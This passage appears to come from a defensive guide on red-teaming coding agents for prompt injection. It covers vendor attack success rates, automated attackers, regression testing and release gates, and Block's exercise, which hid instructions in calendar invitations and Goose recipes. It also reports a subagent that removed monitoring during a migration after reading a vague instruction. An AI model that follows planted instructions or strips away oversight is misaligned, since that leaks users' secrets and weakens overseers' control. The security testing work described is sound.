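Search takes more compute than replay because each attack requires running an attacker, the target and usually a judge. Zhang and colleagues estimate that each round takes about three model calls, excluding tool use and retries, so their 1,000-round tests needed around 3,000 calls. Rounds within a search must run in order because each depends on the last, but separate searches can run at the same time.

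AHA needed 1,228 attack runs for all 18 settings, or about 68 per setting. Each run was limited to ten minutes, so the runs for one setting would take at most about 11 hours, plus the time AHA's own agents need. That could roughly fit into one night. However, the number of attack runs understates how much computation AHA uses, because several agents using a leading model work on each run.

Small trained attackers could reduce the cost of automated attacks. Zhou and colleagues collected successful attacks by DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion parameters, and used them to train a model with 8 billion. They then trained the smaller model further with reinforcement learning. Its success rate more than doubled and exceeded that of DeepSeek-R1.

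Stopping tests too early can waste the money spent on them. In one set of CART runs, the measured failure rate varied a lot at first and stabilized only after more than 200 tests. A company with a small budget would probably learn more from one thorough search of its most dangerous boundary than from a few attempts at each of a dozen boundaries.

### Use by criminals

Criminals can use the same methods. Mao et al. and Zhang et al. have released their code, and a small attacking model is cheap to run. Keeping the company's repository agent private offers limited protection, because an attacker can install Claude Code or Codex, build a similar setup and practise on it without alerting anyone. Judging by the 88% figure, practice on a different model would probably still be useful.

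Defenders have some advantages over outside attackers. They can give the attacking model the harness's source code, the real configuration and complete traces, and a model vendor can include the agent's private reasoning. Defenders can also fix the weaknesses they find, but an attacker needs only one that they missed.

Withholding the methods would now achieve little, since several are public. But a company should restrict access to its findings about unfixed weaknesses as tightly as access to its passwords. A collection of attacks that work against its agent is close to a set of instructions for breaking in, and the theft of agent transcripts before the October attack on Cursor's marketplace shows that such records can leak.

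### What human testers still find

An automated attacker searches only within a test that people have defined. For AHA, a person supplies the harness, the judge, and the place where the attacker may put text. Within those limits, AHA can find a new pretext for a bug report. It couldn't have found Plugin4Shell, because no text in a bug report changes which commit git selects. It also couldn't have discovered that Cline had deleted the wrong token.

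People can also direct a model's search. In Microsoft's attack on Claude Code's GitHub Action, the testing model could do much of the work, but it made no progress until people gave it the source code and decided what it should look at.

Johann Rehberger's attack on auto mode worked after an outside evaluation had recorded no successes, which suggests that people are also good at finding attacks beyond a fixed list. But the evaluation used set scenarios, so an adaptive automated attacker might have found the same weakness.

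However, OpenAI says its automated attacker found strategies that its human testers had missed. A program can also try hundreds of variations overnight, which would be tedious for a person.

People are also needed to notice when a test is wrong. In early DTap tests, Mao and colleagues found that agents with their usual file and shell tools tended to use those tools or ask the user a question, and never touched the simulated services. The judge detected no change in those services and scored the attacks as failures, as if the agents had refused. The researchers removed the built-in tools so that the agents had to use the services. An automated attacker would have kept searching and recorded its failures as evidence that the agent was safe.

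## What published attack success rates do and do not show

Most companies see a model vendor's attack success rates long before they measure their own. Vendors usually publish these rates in a *system card*, a report on how a new model did in tests. One model's rates can range from 0% to nearly 80% depending on the test, so a rate means little without a description of how the vendor measured it.

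### One rate in detail

In July 2026, Anthropic reported in its system card for Claude Opus 5 that a single indirect prompt injection succeeded against the model 0.2% of the time. The figure comes from the Indirect Prompt Injection (IPI) benchmark, which Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI systems, built with the UK AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and several model developers.

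The attacks came from people tasked with breaking leading models in 28 scenarios, which covered coding, computer use (where an agent clicks and types on a screen) and other tools. Each attack was meant to cause irreversible harm, such as leaking private data or sending money. The benchmark consists of 1,130 of these attacks, chosen because they worked well across several models, with duplicates removed.

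The benchmark dates from early 2026, so its attacks are older than Opus 5. The 0.2% attack success rate measures how well Opus 5 resists attacks that had already worked on other models, and an attacker who studied Opus 5 might succeed more often.

Anthropic tested the Claude models without the extra safeguards that its products add, but it tested other vendors' models through their public services, which may include safeguards. If anything, this should have made Claude look worse. The table gives the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once within 15 attempts. The figure for Fable 5 comes from The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

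| Model | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 2.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.9% |

Small differences in this table mean little. Fable 5 is Mythos 5 with more safeguards, which the benchmark left out, so the gap between 2.6% and 2.8% is probably due to chance. The tenfold gap between Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol is much too large to be due to chance. Anthropic also tested Gemini 3.1 Pro but warns against comparing it with the others, because it was one of the models that people had attacked to create the benchmark.

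In its September 2026 card for the newer Fable 5.1, Anthropic calls the model its most robust yet on the IPI benchmark. Its injection tests of Fable 5.1 include a fallback in which a classifier can block a request and pass it to the older Opus 4.8, so the results describe two models and a classifier working together. Anthropic now lists Fable 5.1's successor, Fable 5.2, as current.

### What repeated attempts add

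If every attempt had the same independent chance *p* of succeeding, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts would be 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. Published success rates rise more slowly than this as *k* increases.

Gray Swan tested Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) on an older benchmark called Agent Red Teaming (ART). According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, attackers succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the rates would be 38% with ten attempts and 99% with 100.

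Whether unequal scenarios can explain the gap depends on how Gray Swan averaged the results. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Opus 4.5 presents the results in charts without giving a formula. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next model, Opus 4.6, describes ART rates as the probability that an attacker finds a successful attack within the given number of attempts, measured on 19 scenarios. This most naturally means that Gray Swan calculates the probability for each scenario and averages the results.

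With that kind of average, the curve flattens when some scenarios are easier to attack than others. The easy ones fall in the first few attempts, and further attempts on them add nothing. The hard ones hold out. The table compares the reported results with the formula and with two invented mixtures of scenarios:

- In mixture A, each attempt has a 7.5% chance in 63% of the scenarios and no chance in the rest.
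- In mixture B, each attempt has an 8.4% chance in 55% of the scenarios and a 0.2% chance in the rest.

| Attempts | Equal difficulty | Mixture A | Mixture B | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 38% | 34% | 33% | 33.6% |
| 100 | 99% | 63% | 63% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 63% | 94% | Not reported |

Both mixtures fit the reported figures closely, but they imply completely different results for an attacker who makes 1,000 attempts. The published curve therefore can't show what happens beyond its last point. Unequal difficulty may also be only part of the reason the curve flattens, because an agent that resists one wording is likely to resist a similar one, which would have the same effect.

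In mixture A, an attacker with 100 attempts almost always succeeds in some scenarios and never succeeds in others, so the 63% isn't any particular company's risk. To estimate its own risk, a company would need to know which kind of scenario its agent's situation resembles.

The Opus 5 card contains direct evidence that attack scenarios differ in difficulty. In its computer-use test, an automated attacker made 200 attempts at each of 14 scenarios, 2,800 in total. About 15 attempts (0.54%) succeeded, all in the same scenario. If the scenarios had been equally difficult, the successes would have been spread over about nine of them.

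The IPI results flatten in the same way. A single attempt against GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time, and the reported success rate within 15 attempts was 20.0%. It would have been 38% if the attempts were independent and every scenario equally easy to attack.

An attacker can get many attempts without repeating an attack. Anthropic points out that one attack placed on a public web page can reach every agent that reads the page. If 10,000 agents read it and each had a 0.2% chance of following the attacker's instructions, the attacker could expect about 20 successes.

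### Coding, computer use and browsing

The Opus 5 card reports separate tests for three *surfaces*, the kinds of environment an agent works in. The table gives the results with extended thinking (where the model reasons at length before acting) and without added safeguards. The percentage is the share of all attempts that succeeded, and the number in brackets is how many scenarios had at least one successful attempt.

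| Model | Coding | Computer use | Browsing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 0.56% (13 of 40) | 0.54% (1 of 14) | 3.70% (11 of 129) |
| Opus 4.8 | 7.03% (23 of 40) | 7.14% (7 of 14) | 31.5% (81 of 129) |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.31% (7 of 40) | 2.25% (4 of 14) | 0.93% (9 of 129) |
| Mythos 5 | 0.45% (8 of 40) | 0.82% (4 of 14) | 29.7% (71 of 129) |

It is reasonable to compare models within a column, since they faced the same test, but comparing columns is risky. For Opus 5, a smaller share of attempts succeeded in coding than in browsing, yet the attacker succeeded at least once in about a third of the coding scenarios and less than a tenth of the browsing ones. One reason is that the attacker had 200 attempts at each coding scenario and only ten at each browsing scenario.

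The attackers differed too. Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker, carried out the coding and computer-use attacks, while the browsing attacks came from professional red-teamers.

In the Opus 4.6 card, every attack in coding failed, while 17.8% of single attempts in computer use succeeded. The two settings used different scenarios, and Anthropic had just switched to a stronger attacker for computer use. VentureBeat overlooked these differences when it described the results as moving "that same attack" from one setting to the other.

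A model that does well on one surface may do badly on another. Mythos 5 came second on the IPI benchmark, ahead of Sonnet 5, but in the browsing test attacks on it succeeded about 30 times as often as attacks on Sonnet 5. Boris Cherny of Anthropic called Opus 5 "our least prompt injectable model yet" (quoted in Willison, 2026). That was true on the IPI benchmark and in computer use, but Sonnet 5 did better in coding and browsing. In the card, Anthropic claims only that Opus 5 is its most robust Opus-class model.

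The effect of a model's settings can depend on the surface. Turning off extended thinking raised Opus 4.8's attack success rate from 7.03% to 17.44% in coding but lowered it from 31.5% to 17.8% in browsing.

Safeguards can matter more than the model. In the browsing test without auto mode, attacks succeeded more than eight times as often against Opus 4.8 as against Opus 5. When Anthropic repeated the test with auto mode on, there was almost no measured difference between the two models, as no attack succeeded against Opus 5 and only one of about 1,290 succeeded against Opus 4.8.

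The Decoder's headline that Opus 5 may have "solved" browser injection therefore gives the model too much credit, although the article explains that the 0% depends on auto mode. Zero successes in 129 scenarios is also consistent with a success rate of up to about 2% on new scenarios, by the 3/*n* rule.

The owner of a coding agent can't assume that the browsing result applies. In the coding test, Anthropic added the scan of incoming text but not auto mode's classifier. The scan lowered Opus 5's attack success rate from 0.56% to 0.18% of attempts, and the number of scenarios with a successful attack from 13 to four. It also lowered Mythos 5's rate slightly, but the number of scenarios with a successful attack rose from eight to 11. The scan is unlikely to have made Mythos 5 easier to attack, because with only about 35 successes in 8,000 attempts, chance can easily spread them over a few more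 scenarios.

### When the test changes

Anthropic stopped reporting ART in June 2026, when it introduced the IPI benchmark in its card for Sonnet 5. Claude models had been at or near the best possible score on ART for several releases. When almost every attack fails, a benchmark can't separate a good model from a slightly better one, because the difference depends on a few lucky attempts. According to Anthropic, the IPI scenarios are more varied and realistic, include computer use, and reveal more with fewer attempts.

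Replacing the benchmark makes it impossible to track attack success rates from the old one to the new one. Opus 5's 2.0% within 15 attempts can't be compared with any ART result, because the attacks, scenarios and number of attempts all differ.

ART's results weren't comparable over time either. In November 2025, The Decoder reported an attack success rate of 63% within 100 attempts for Opus 4.5. Three months later, Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.6 listed 16.5% for Opus 4.5. The Decoder's figure probably includes direct injection and jailbreaking, which the later card leaves out, and Anthropic and Gray Swan had corrected grading errors between the two reports. Someone who saw only the two numbers might have thought Anthropic had greatly improved the model.

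A better attacker can raise the attack success rate even when the model stays the same. In November, Shade failed to break Opus 4.5 in computer use even with 200 attempts per scenario, as long as the model used extended thinking. That left nothing to measure, so Gray Swan supplied a stronger version of Shade. In February, the new version broke the same model in 78.6% of scenarios with the same number of attempts. The earlier 0% therefore reflected the first attacker's limits as much as the model's strength.

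The browsing results are the easiest to misread because the test scenarios changed between measurements. Attacks succeeded in 0.29% of attempts against Opus 4.6 and in 31.5% against Opus 4.8. Before the second measurement, Anthropic replaced 389 scenarios with 129 selected ones in which the agent always saw the attack. The Opus 5 card has no result for Opus 4.6 on the new scenarios, so comparing the two cards can't show how much of the roughly hundredfold increase came from the model.

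Comparisons of attack success rates over time are reliable only if the old and new models take the same test. Anthropic ran both Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 on the IPI benchmark, so the drop in attack success rate from 5.5% to 2.0% is a real improvement against the benchmark's attacks. The benchmark may not stay useful for long, because a model with a 0.2% attack success rate for a single attempt has little room to improve.

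### Different vendors, different rankings

Vendors also choose their own tests, and the choice can reverse a ranking of models. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives OpenAI's results for indirect injection, as updated in August 2026. On average, 3.77% of attacks succeeded against Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna. On the IPI benchmark, Sol was the most robust of the three and Luna the least, by a wide margin.

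The two sets of results could both be right. OpenAI used its own environments and averaged over attempts, while the IPI figures allow 15 attempts. OpenAI's figures also differ by less than one percentage point. A buyer choosing among these three models for an agent that reads strangers' text should probably give more weight to the IPI ranking, because its gaps are larger and OpenAI didn't design the test alone. But that ranking comes from Anthropic, a competitor, so an independent repeat would be welcome.

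Some vendors publish much less. VentureBeat compared the documents available around June 2026:

- Anthropic had tested Opus 4.8 on four surfaces and showed how success grew with repeated attempts on three of them.
- OpenAI gave a single score for GPT-5.5, based on known attacks against one surface, its connectors to other services.
- Google published no injection results for its Gemini 3 models.
- Meta offered the 97 tasks of AgentDojo for its open models.

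A missing figure doesn't mean that a model is weak, but a vendor that leaves one out avoids the bad headlines that come from reporting the surface where its model does worst. VentureBeat's article, for instance, led with Anthropic's 31% figure for browsing.

### Low rates and successful attacks

Researchers keep breaking into products whose models have low published attack success rates. Days after Claude Cowork launched in January 2026, the security firm PromptArmor showed that an attacker could steal a user's documents through it with a file disguised as a skill. VentureBeat reports that the attack worked on both Claude Haiku and Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had called its most robust model two months earlier.

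PromptArmor's demonstration is compatible with the Opus 4.6 card, in which persistent attackers succeed more than half the time, but neither result confirms the other. The card's figure comes from a computer-use test with 200 attempts per scenario, and the demonstration has no success rate. VentureBeat therefore overstates the connection when it treats the demonstration as confirmation of the card.

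Benchmarks differ from such attacks partly in how much the attacker knows about the target. In the coding test, even Shade, an adaptive attacker, practised on earlier models before Anthropic used it against Opus 5. Someone who attacks the current product directly, as Rehberger did with Opus 5 in auto mode, can learn from every refusal.

A model benchmark also can't detect faults in the rest of the runtime, such as Plugin4Shell or the gap in Cowork's network filter that PromptArmor's attack needed.

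An average success rate also understates the risk in the weakest scenario. In the computer-use test of Opus 5, the attacker broke only one scenario, where its chance of success per attempt was about 7.5%. If attempts there were independent, an attacker who had found that scenario would have about a 96% chance of succeeding at least once in 40 attempts. The same calculation using the average rate of 0.54% gives only about 19%.

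Field results have their own bias, because researchers publish the attacks that work and seldom count the ones they abandoned. Rehberger's ten successes in 15 runs came from one good attack, and most attacks on the same agent would do much worse.

Benchmarks can also exaggerate the danger. Anthropic notes that its automated attackers optimise against the test scenarios, while real attackers usually don't know how a company has set up its agent and risk detection. This is a fair point about private set-ups, but it applies less to a popular product in its default configuration, which an attacker can install and practise on.

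Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, says that preventing prompt injection is impossible in general, but that developers are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases. The published rates support the second claim. They can't settle the first, because even a perfect score would cover only the attacks in the test.

### What a buyer can infer

If the company with the repository agent is choosing a model, it can conclude from the Opus 5 card that Opus 5 resists injection better than Opus 4.8, because Opus 5 did better on every surface, with and without extended thinking. The attack success rate of 43.9% within 15 attempts is also a serious warning for an agent that reads strangers' bug reports. The choice between Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 is less clear, because Sonnet 5 resisted injection slightly better in coding and Opus 5 did better on the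 IPI benchmark. The company could reasonably choose between them on price or code quality.

The company can't turn any of these rates into the probability of a breach this year. It would also need to know how many attackers will try, how good their attacks will be, and what the agent could do if an attack succeeded. Multiplying 0.2% by the number of bug reports would be meaningless, because most reports contain no attack and the few attacks that do arrive may have been written for this agent.

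An organization deploying an agent cannot assume that a model's published attack success rate will hold in its own harness. Mao and colleagues found that changing the harness could reverse which of two set-ups was more vulnerable. Much of the danger also depends on the agent's permissions in that deployment, which no model vendor has seen.

VentureBeat recommends that buyers ask every vendor for attack success rates by surface and by number of attempts, and commission an independent test before they deploy an agent. A buyer should also ask for the number of successes in each scenario, the date of the last change to the attacker, and the exact safeguards in place. It can then check the scenarios that resemble its own agent's work, such as a coding task that involves reading a stranger's bug report, because a failure there would matter more to it than the average rate.

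## Running the tests as the system changes

Many projects already run automated tests on every change, mostly of the ordinary software around the model. Qwen Code has more than 300 such tests, but Ben Sghaier and colleagues found that none tried the agent on representative coding tasks. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps* (Dai, Openja and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 157 open-source agent projects and reports that tests for hostile input, or for failures that emerge only over several tool calls, are rare.

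### From a change to a retest

For the repository agent, a working cycle could have eight steps:

1. **Record the snapshot.** A script saves the model's identifier, the harness version, the permission rules, the allowed addresses, every tool description, and a hash of each prompt, instruction file and skill.
2. **Detect a change.** The script compares the current set-up with the saved one before each session. A newly published attack or the passage of time can also start the cycle, although neither alters the snapshot.
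3. **Choose the tests.** Each stored test has labels for the parts it depends on, so an edited skill calls up the tests that use it.
4. **Run them.** The tests run on a copy with the proposed change, while developers keep using the approved version.
5. **Triage.** Someone confirms the evidence and decides whether the model, the harness or the test itself was at fault. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds a useful rule: if the record can't explain a failure, that is a second finding.
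6. **Fix the cause**, where possible with a control that doesn't depend on the model.
7. **Store the attack** in the regression suite with its evidence and snapshot.
8. **Test again**, with the original attack, reworded versions and ordinary tasks.

The last step needs more runs when the original failure was rare. By the same calculation as for a clean audit, seven clean runs after the repair are fairly convincing if the attack had succeeded 35% of the time, but it takes 149 clean runs to be as convincing if it had succeeded 2% of the time. A repair outside the model is easier to confirm. For example, if the company removes a password from the machine, a script can check that the password is gone.

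OpenAI's *The defender’s window is closing*, which is about software flaws in general, says that reproducing a flaw and verifying its fix both require isolated, reproducible environments. The saved snapshot helps because an engineer can use it to rebuild the version that failed.

### What each trigger calls for

The table matches each trigger to tests and to what a failure has the power to stop.

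| Trigger | Tests | What a failure can block |
|---|---|---|
| New model | The whole regression suite, ordinary tasks and a new automated search | The switch to the new model |
| Edited prompt or instruction file | Attacks on the behavior that the text governs, and a sample of the rest | The edit |
| Skill update | A hash check, a review of the differences, and attacks during tasks that use the skill | The update; the old version stays in use |
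| Wider permission | Scripted attempts at everything the permission opens up, then planted instructions that try to exploit it | The permission |
| New tool | A comparison of what the tool declares with what it does, then hostile descriptions and results | The connection to the tool |
| Published attack | A harmless copy of the attack, within a day | The affected function, which the security team can switch off |
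| Elapsed time | The whole suite once a month | Nothing until someone confirms a failure, then the affected function |

Even a minor edit to a prompt may need a security test. IT-Online's *When AI goes rogue, the right words matter* (2026) describes a study in which Mithil Roshan and Shashank Nagesh strengthened the security wording in coding agents' prompts. The success rate of single-message attacks fell from 19.48% to 2.60%, and that of attacks spread over several exchanges fell from 75% to 46.88%. The samples may have been small, since those percentages would fit a drop from 15 to 2 successes in 77 single-message attacks and from 24 to 15 in 32 of the longer ones. Still, an editor who shortens a prompt could remove wording that was making attacks less likely to succeed.

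A vague instruction can do damage even without an attacker. IT-Online also reports that in October 2026 an OpenAI coding agent told a subagent to preserve monitoring "as appropriate" during a software migration, and the subagent took this as permission to remove the monitoring. So after an edit to AGENTS.md, the company should also check that the agent's logs and alerts still work.

Ordinary scanners, which inspect a skill without running it, are a weak first check. *SkillSecurer* (2026) cites a benchmark of 3,944 malicious and 4,000 harmless skills, on which these scanners caught only 21–35% of prompt-injection and agent-control attacks. Detectors based on language models caught 98% at best. That figure doesn't show how often they raised false alarms, but it is a good reason to add such a detector. The company still has to test the new skill in its own runtime.

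When an agent's permissions widen, the tests have to try every route to the same effect, because a control on one route may not cover another. Dai and colleagues found that 152 of the 157 projects offered several routes to similar powers, such as a file tool and a shell that can both write files. Of those 152 projects, 142 had some form of approval and 106 had some form of sandbox, but the reviewers didn't record whether these controls worked.

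The limit for published attacks is one day because criminals move fast. According to Thoughtworks, the security firm Wiz tracked one group through attacks on several development tools, in which stolen credentials led to further break-ins within hours. If a published attack might already have exposed a real credential, the company should replace that credential before testing.

### Quick checks, nightly runs, searches and exercises

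Developers will look for ways around a check that delays every small edit by several hours, so the quick check should take about 15 minutes. Scripts compare hashes, inspect permissions and try forbidden connections. Then the agent faces a few attacks that have worked before.

The nightly run is broader. If the company writes ten tests for each of Promptfoo's 13 risk classes, ten machines can finish all 130 in under two hours at six minutes a test.

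An automated search takes a weekend or longer and should concentrate on one dangerous boundary, such as access to the database password. It is worth running after a model change and otherwise about once a month. Zhang and colleagues designed CART so that the same search loop can run as a short check in a build pipeline or a longer review before a release, and its findings can become regression tests.

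Human exercises are the slowest and take the most staff time. Twice a year, the company could give a few people a goal and let them combine methods that no automated test covers, such as a planted instruction and a phone call to a developer.

### Release gates

A *release gate* is a rule that decides whether a change may go ahead. The same attack can fail on one run and succeed on the next, so a gate that compares two failure counts will sometimes block or allow a change because of chance.

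Suppose the model followed planted instructions in 2 of 100 runs in the approved version and in 7 of 100 with a proposed skill update. The harness refused the resulting call every time, so nothing leaked. If the two versions were equally vulnerable, chance alone would split the nine failures at least this unevenly about 17% of the time. The new version would have needed ten failures to meet the usual 5% standard for clear evidence.

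That result doesn't show that the update is harmless either. If the true rates were 2% and 7%, comparing 100 runs of each version would miss the difference more than half the time. The company would need about 270 runs of each for an 80% chance of detecting it.

A better gate has a third option, which is to keep testing. Suppose the company can accept a rate of 2% but not 7%. It could adopt this rule before it sees any results:

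| Failures in the first 100 runs | Decision |
|---|---|
| 0–3 | Pass |
| 4–9 | Run 200 more, and block if the total reaches 13 |
| 10 or more | Block |

If the true rate is 2%, the update passes immediately about 86% of the time, and the rule wrongly blocks it less than 1% of the time. If the true rate is 7%, the update gets through about 9% of the time. These figures assume that runs are independent, but repeated runs of the same attack are not.

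The rule compares each version with a fixed limit. If a company compared each version only with the previous one, it could accept a series of small increases in vulnerability, none of them clear on its own, that add up to a large one.

Secrets need a stricter gate, where one verified leak blocks the change. A leak is verified when the canary appears in a stand-in service's records and someone has ruled out contamination from an earlier run. One leak is enough because it proves that a path to the secret exists, whatever the failure rate, and nobody can take back a leaked secret.

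Once an agent fails this gate, a clean rerun must not count as a pass. An agent that leaks in 2% of runs will get through 20 reruns without a leak about two-thirds of the time. The company also has to set the number of runs in advance, because otherwise a team in a hurry could improve its chances of passing by testing less. An agent that leaks once in 1,000 runs on average would fail the gate about 10% of the time with 100 runs and 63% of the time with 1,000.

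Some blocked updates will contain security fixes, so one named person should be able to make an exception, with a written reason and an expiry date, and narrow the agent's permissions until the exception ends.

### A skill update and a wider permission

On the same morning, the marketplace skill for writing pull-request descriptions gets a new version, and a developer asks to let the repository agent install packages without approval. The company tests both changes together because people would use them together. If a test fails and the cause isn't obvious, the company tests each change separately.

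After a quick check of 20 runs, the agent goes through four batches, with two runs of each test:

- 50 attacks try to get secrets into a pull-request description (100 runs).
- 50 attacks try to get the agent to install a hostile test package (100 runs).
- 25 attacks combine the two (50 runs).
- 25 ordinary tasks show whether the agent still does its job (50 runs).

In the first batch, the model follows the planted text in 7 of 100 runs, though the harness stops every call. The rule then requires 200 more runs, in which the model fails twice. The total of nine failures is below the threshold of 13, so the skill passes.

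In the second batch, the agent installs a test package whose installation script reads the fake database password and sends it to the stand-in registry. This happens only once, but it blocks the permission. The company changes the request so that the agent can install only packages the project already uses, in a sandbox that holds no secrets. It then repeats the second and third batches and finds no problems.

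The cost estimate uses assumed prices of $5 per million tokens that the model reads and $25 per million that it writes. It also assumes that an average run takes six minutes, in which the model reads 400,000 tokens and writes 10,000. The reading count is high because the harness resends the growing context on every pass. One run then costs $2.00 + $0.25 = $2.25. A company would substitute its own vendor's current prices.

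| Step | Runs | Machine hours | Model cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick check | 20 | 2 | $45 |
| Four batches | 300 | 30 | $675 |
| Extra runs for the skill | 200 | 20 | $450 |
| Two batches after the repair | 150 | 15 | $338 |
| Quick check of the final version | 20 | 2 | $45 |
| Total | 690 | 69 | $1,553 |

With ten machines, the runs take about seven hours. If triage and repair take eight hours of an engineer's time at $100 an hour, that adds $800. If both changes had passed on the first attempt, the model cost would have been $720.

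### How model vendors run the cycle

OpenAI has published the fullest account of a vendor's red-teaming cycle. When its automated attacker finds a new class of attack on the Atlas browser agent, OpenAI trains updated models against it, prioritizing the attacks that still succeed. Engineers also use the attack records to improve monitoring, the safety instructions in the model's context and other safeguards. The cycle can also start when OpenAI sees real attackers use a new technique and imitates it. After one round, in December 2025, OpenAI released a retrained model to all Atlas users.

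By July 2026 this had become part of ordinary model training. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes a stronger automated attacker and reports that OpenAI has used it or its predecessors to train every production model since GPT-5.3. An early version discovered "fake chain-of-thought" attacks, which imitate the model's own reasoning. Their success rate reached at least 95% against GPT-5.1 but was below 10% against GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also checked that the newer model had not become safer merely by refusing more legitimate requests.

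OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 Sol on attacks from GPT-Red and reports that the model fails on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections. This result shows mainly that the training worked against that attacker. The human-written indirect attacks in the IPI benchmark succeeded far more often against the same model.

The company with the repository agent can't retrain its model. It benefits from OpenAI's cycle only when it adopts a new version, and it has to make its own repairs in permissions, tools and the sandbox.

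Google also runs automated attacks against successive models. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes a test in which the user asks for a summary and a hostile email contains instructions to send the user's secrets to an attacker. Gemini 2.0 resisted some attack methods better than Gemini 1.5 had, but its greater capability also helped attackers who used it to write persuasive attacks. Google thinks the smaller Flash-Lite model did better than Flash against two methods because it was less capable rather than more secure. A new model can therefore improve against one method and get worse against another, which an average over all methods would hide.

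Google DeepMind's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes testing defences against fixed attacks, then against adaptive ones, and then adversarially training the model. CART shows what Microsoft's researchers can do but is weak evidence of what its product teams do routinely. Anthropic's system cards and the tests of auto mode show that the company repeats its injection tests for new models and pays outside firms to attack them.

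None of these accounts includes an average time from discovery to repair, and individual cases vary widely. Anthropic took no more than six days to fix the flaw that Microsoft found in its GitHub Action. Cline removed its issue agent within 30 minutes of Khan's publication, but Khan had first reported the problem 39 days earlier. A company that wants to measure its own speed should record when it received a report, confirmed the attack and released a repair, and when users were running the repair, which can be much later than its release.

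### Block's exercise against Goose

In a red-team exercise, the payments company Block attacked its own employees through Goose, the open-source agent it had developed. Block's *How We Red-Teamed Our Own AI Agent* is useful mainly because it describes the failures in detail. Conffab's *Block red-teamed its own AI agent to run an infostealer* (2026) reposts a press report from January 14, 2026, but ZenML's *Red Teaming an Internal AI Agent Through Prompt Injection and Social Engineering* dates the exercise to 2024.

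The red team ran three campaigns:

1. It sent calendar invitations with instructions hidden in invisible characters. An employee who asked Goose about the day's meetings would bring the text into the agent's context. After about five days, no attack had succeeded.
2. It hid the instructions in a "recipe", a shareable Goose workflow whose text went into the system prompt, and walked employees through it in a fake training session. Several people ran the recipe, but a typing error in the hidden text stopped the malicious program from running.
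3. It contacted Goose's developers with a convincing bug report about Arabic text. An employee opened the attached recipe to investigate, and the program ran.

Block's detection team noticed the activity shortly afterward and isolated the machine. Block then hid calendar invitations from unknown senders, made Goose show a recipe's instructions before loading it, and stripped the invisible characters.

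The first campaign failed for reasons that had little to do with security. Google limited the testers to about 50 invitations a day. Employees used many different models, and an attack tuned for one might not work on another. During the campaign, an update to the calendar's MCP server made it fetch the wrong dates, so the agent often didn't see the planted text. If Block had stored that attack and marked it "resisted", a later repair to the calendar server could have unexpectedly made it work again.

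A nightly suite would not have included a fake meeting or tested whether the detection team was watching.

### Outside testers and competitions

An outside tester doesn't share the company's assumptions about where an attack will come from. In a bug bounty, the company pays for each valid report, but the amount may be small, like the $100 Anthropic paid Aonan Guan.

Public competitions bring in many attackers at once. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a three-week contest with $40,000 in prizes. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios, 15 of which involved coding agents. They succeeded 8,648 times, and success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. The prize money came to less than $5 per successful attack, excluding the cost of running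 the models and the contest.

In the contest, an attack counted only if it also met conditions such as hiding the harm from the user in the agent's final reply. In other respects the contest was easier than a real attack, because participants could see the conversation so far and knew exactly which action to aim for. Participants kept succeeding at a steady rate until the end, so a longer contest would probably have found more successful attacks.

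Dziemian and colleagues gave each participating vendor the attacks on its own models and plan to repeat the contest every quarter with new scenarios. The published attack strategies are more useful to the repository agent's owner than the ranking, because they can prompt new tests.

### Tools for testing a runtime that acts

Some testing tools judge only a model's reply, which isn't enough for a runtime.

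| Tool | What it can test | What the company still has to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Promptfoo | 13 risks specific to coding agents, using canaries, file hashes and command records | Fresh workspaces, and a connection that returns the agent's actions |
| garak | A language model's response to a large catalogue of known attacks | A way to deliver the attacks through the agent's real inputs |
| PyRIT | Attacks over several messages, scored on tool calls | The runtime, and checks on files and services |
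| Inspect | An agent with tools in a sandbox | Scenarios that match the company's own set-up |
| MiDojo | The deployed agent, through fake versions of its tools | Attacks that arrive by other routes |

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites Microsoft's PyRIT and the UK AI Security Institute's Inspect as examples of tools that are being adapted from testing models to testing agents.

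Red Hat (2026) built MiDojo to test an agent in the environment where it runs, without rebuilding that environment in a simulator. Fake tools sit between the agent and the real ones. They can pass a request on, add hostile text to the answer or record what the agent does. MiDojo can also deliver garak's attacks this way, which turns a test of the model into a test of the runtime. MiDojo scores security and task completion separately, and marks a run "not applicable" if the agent never read the attack.

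Red Hat's design passes requests to real tools, so a test can reach real systems. When testing the repository agent, the company should therefore connect MiDojo to the stand-in services from the invoice test.

Promptfoo is the closest match for a coding agent, but OpenAI (2026) announced in March that it was acquiring the company and would continue the open-source project. A customer who uses Promptfoo to compare Codex with Claude Code would then depend on a tool owned by one of the competitors. This conflict of interest matters mostly for attacks and judgments that a language model produces, because anyone can inspect the open-source code and a canary in a log is the same evidence whoever owns the tool.

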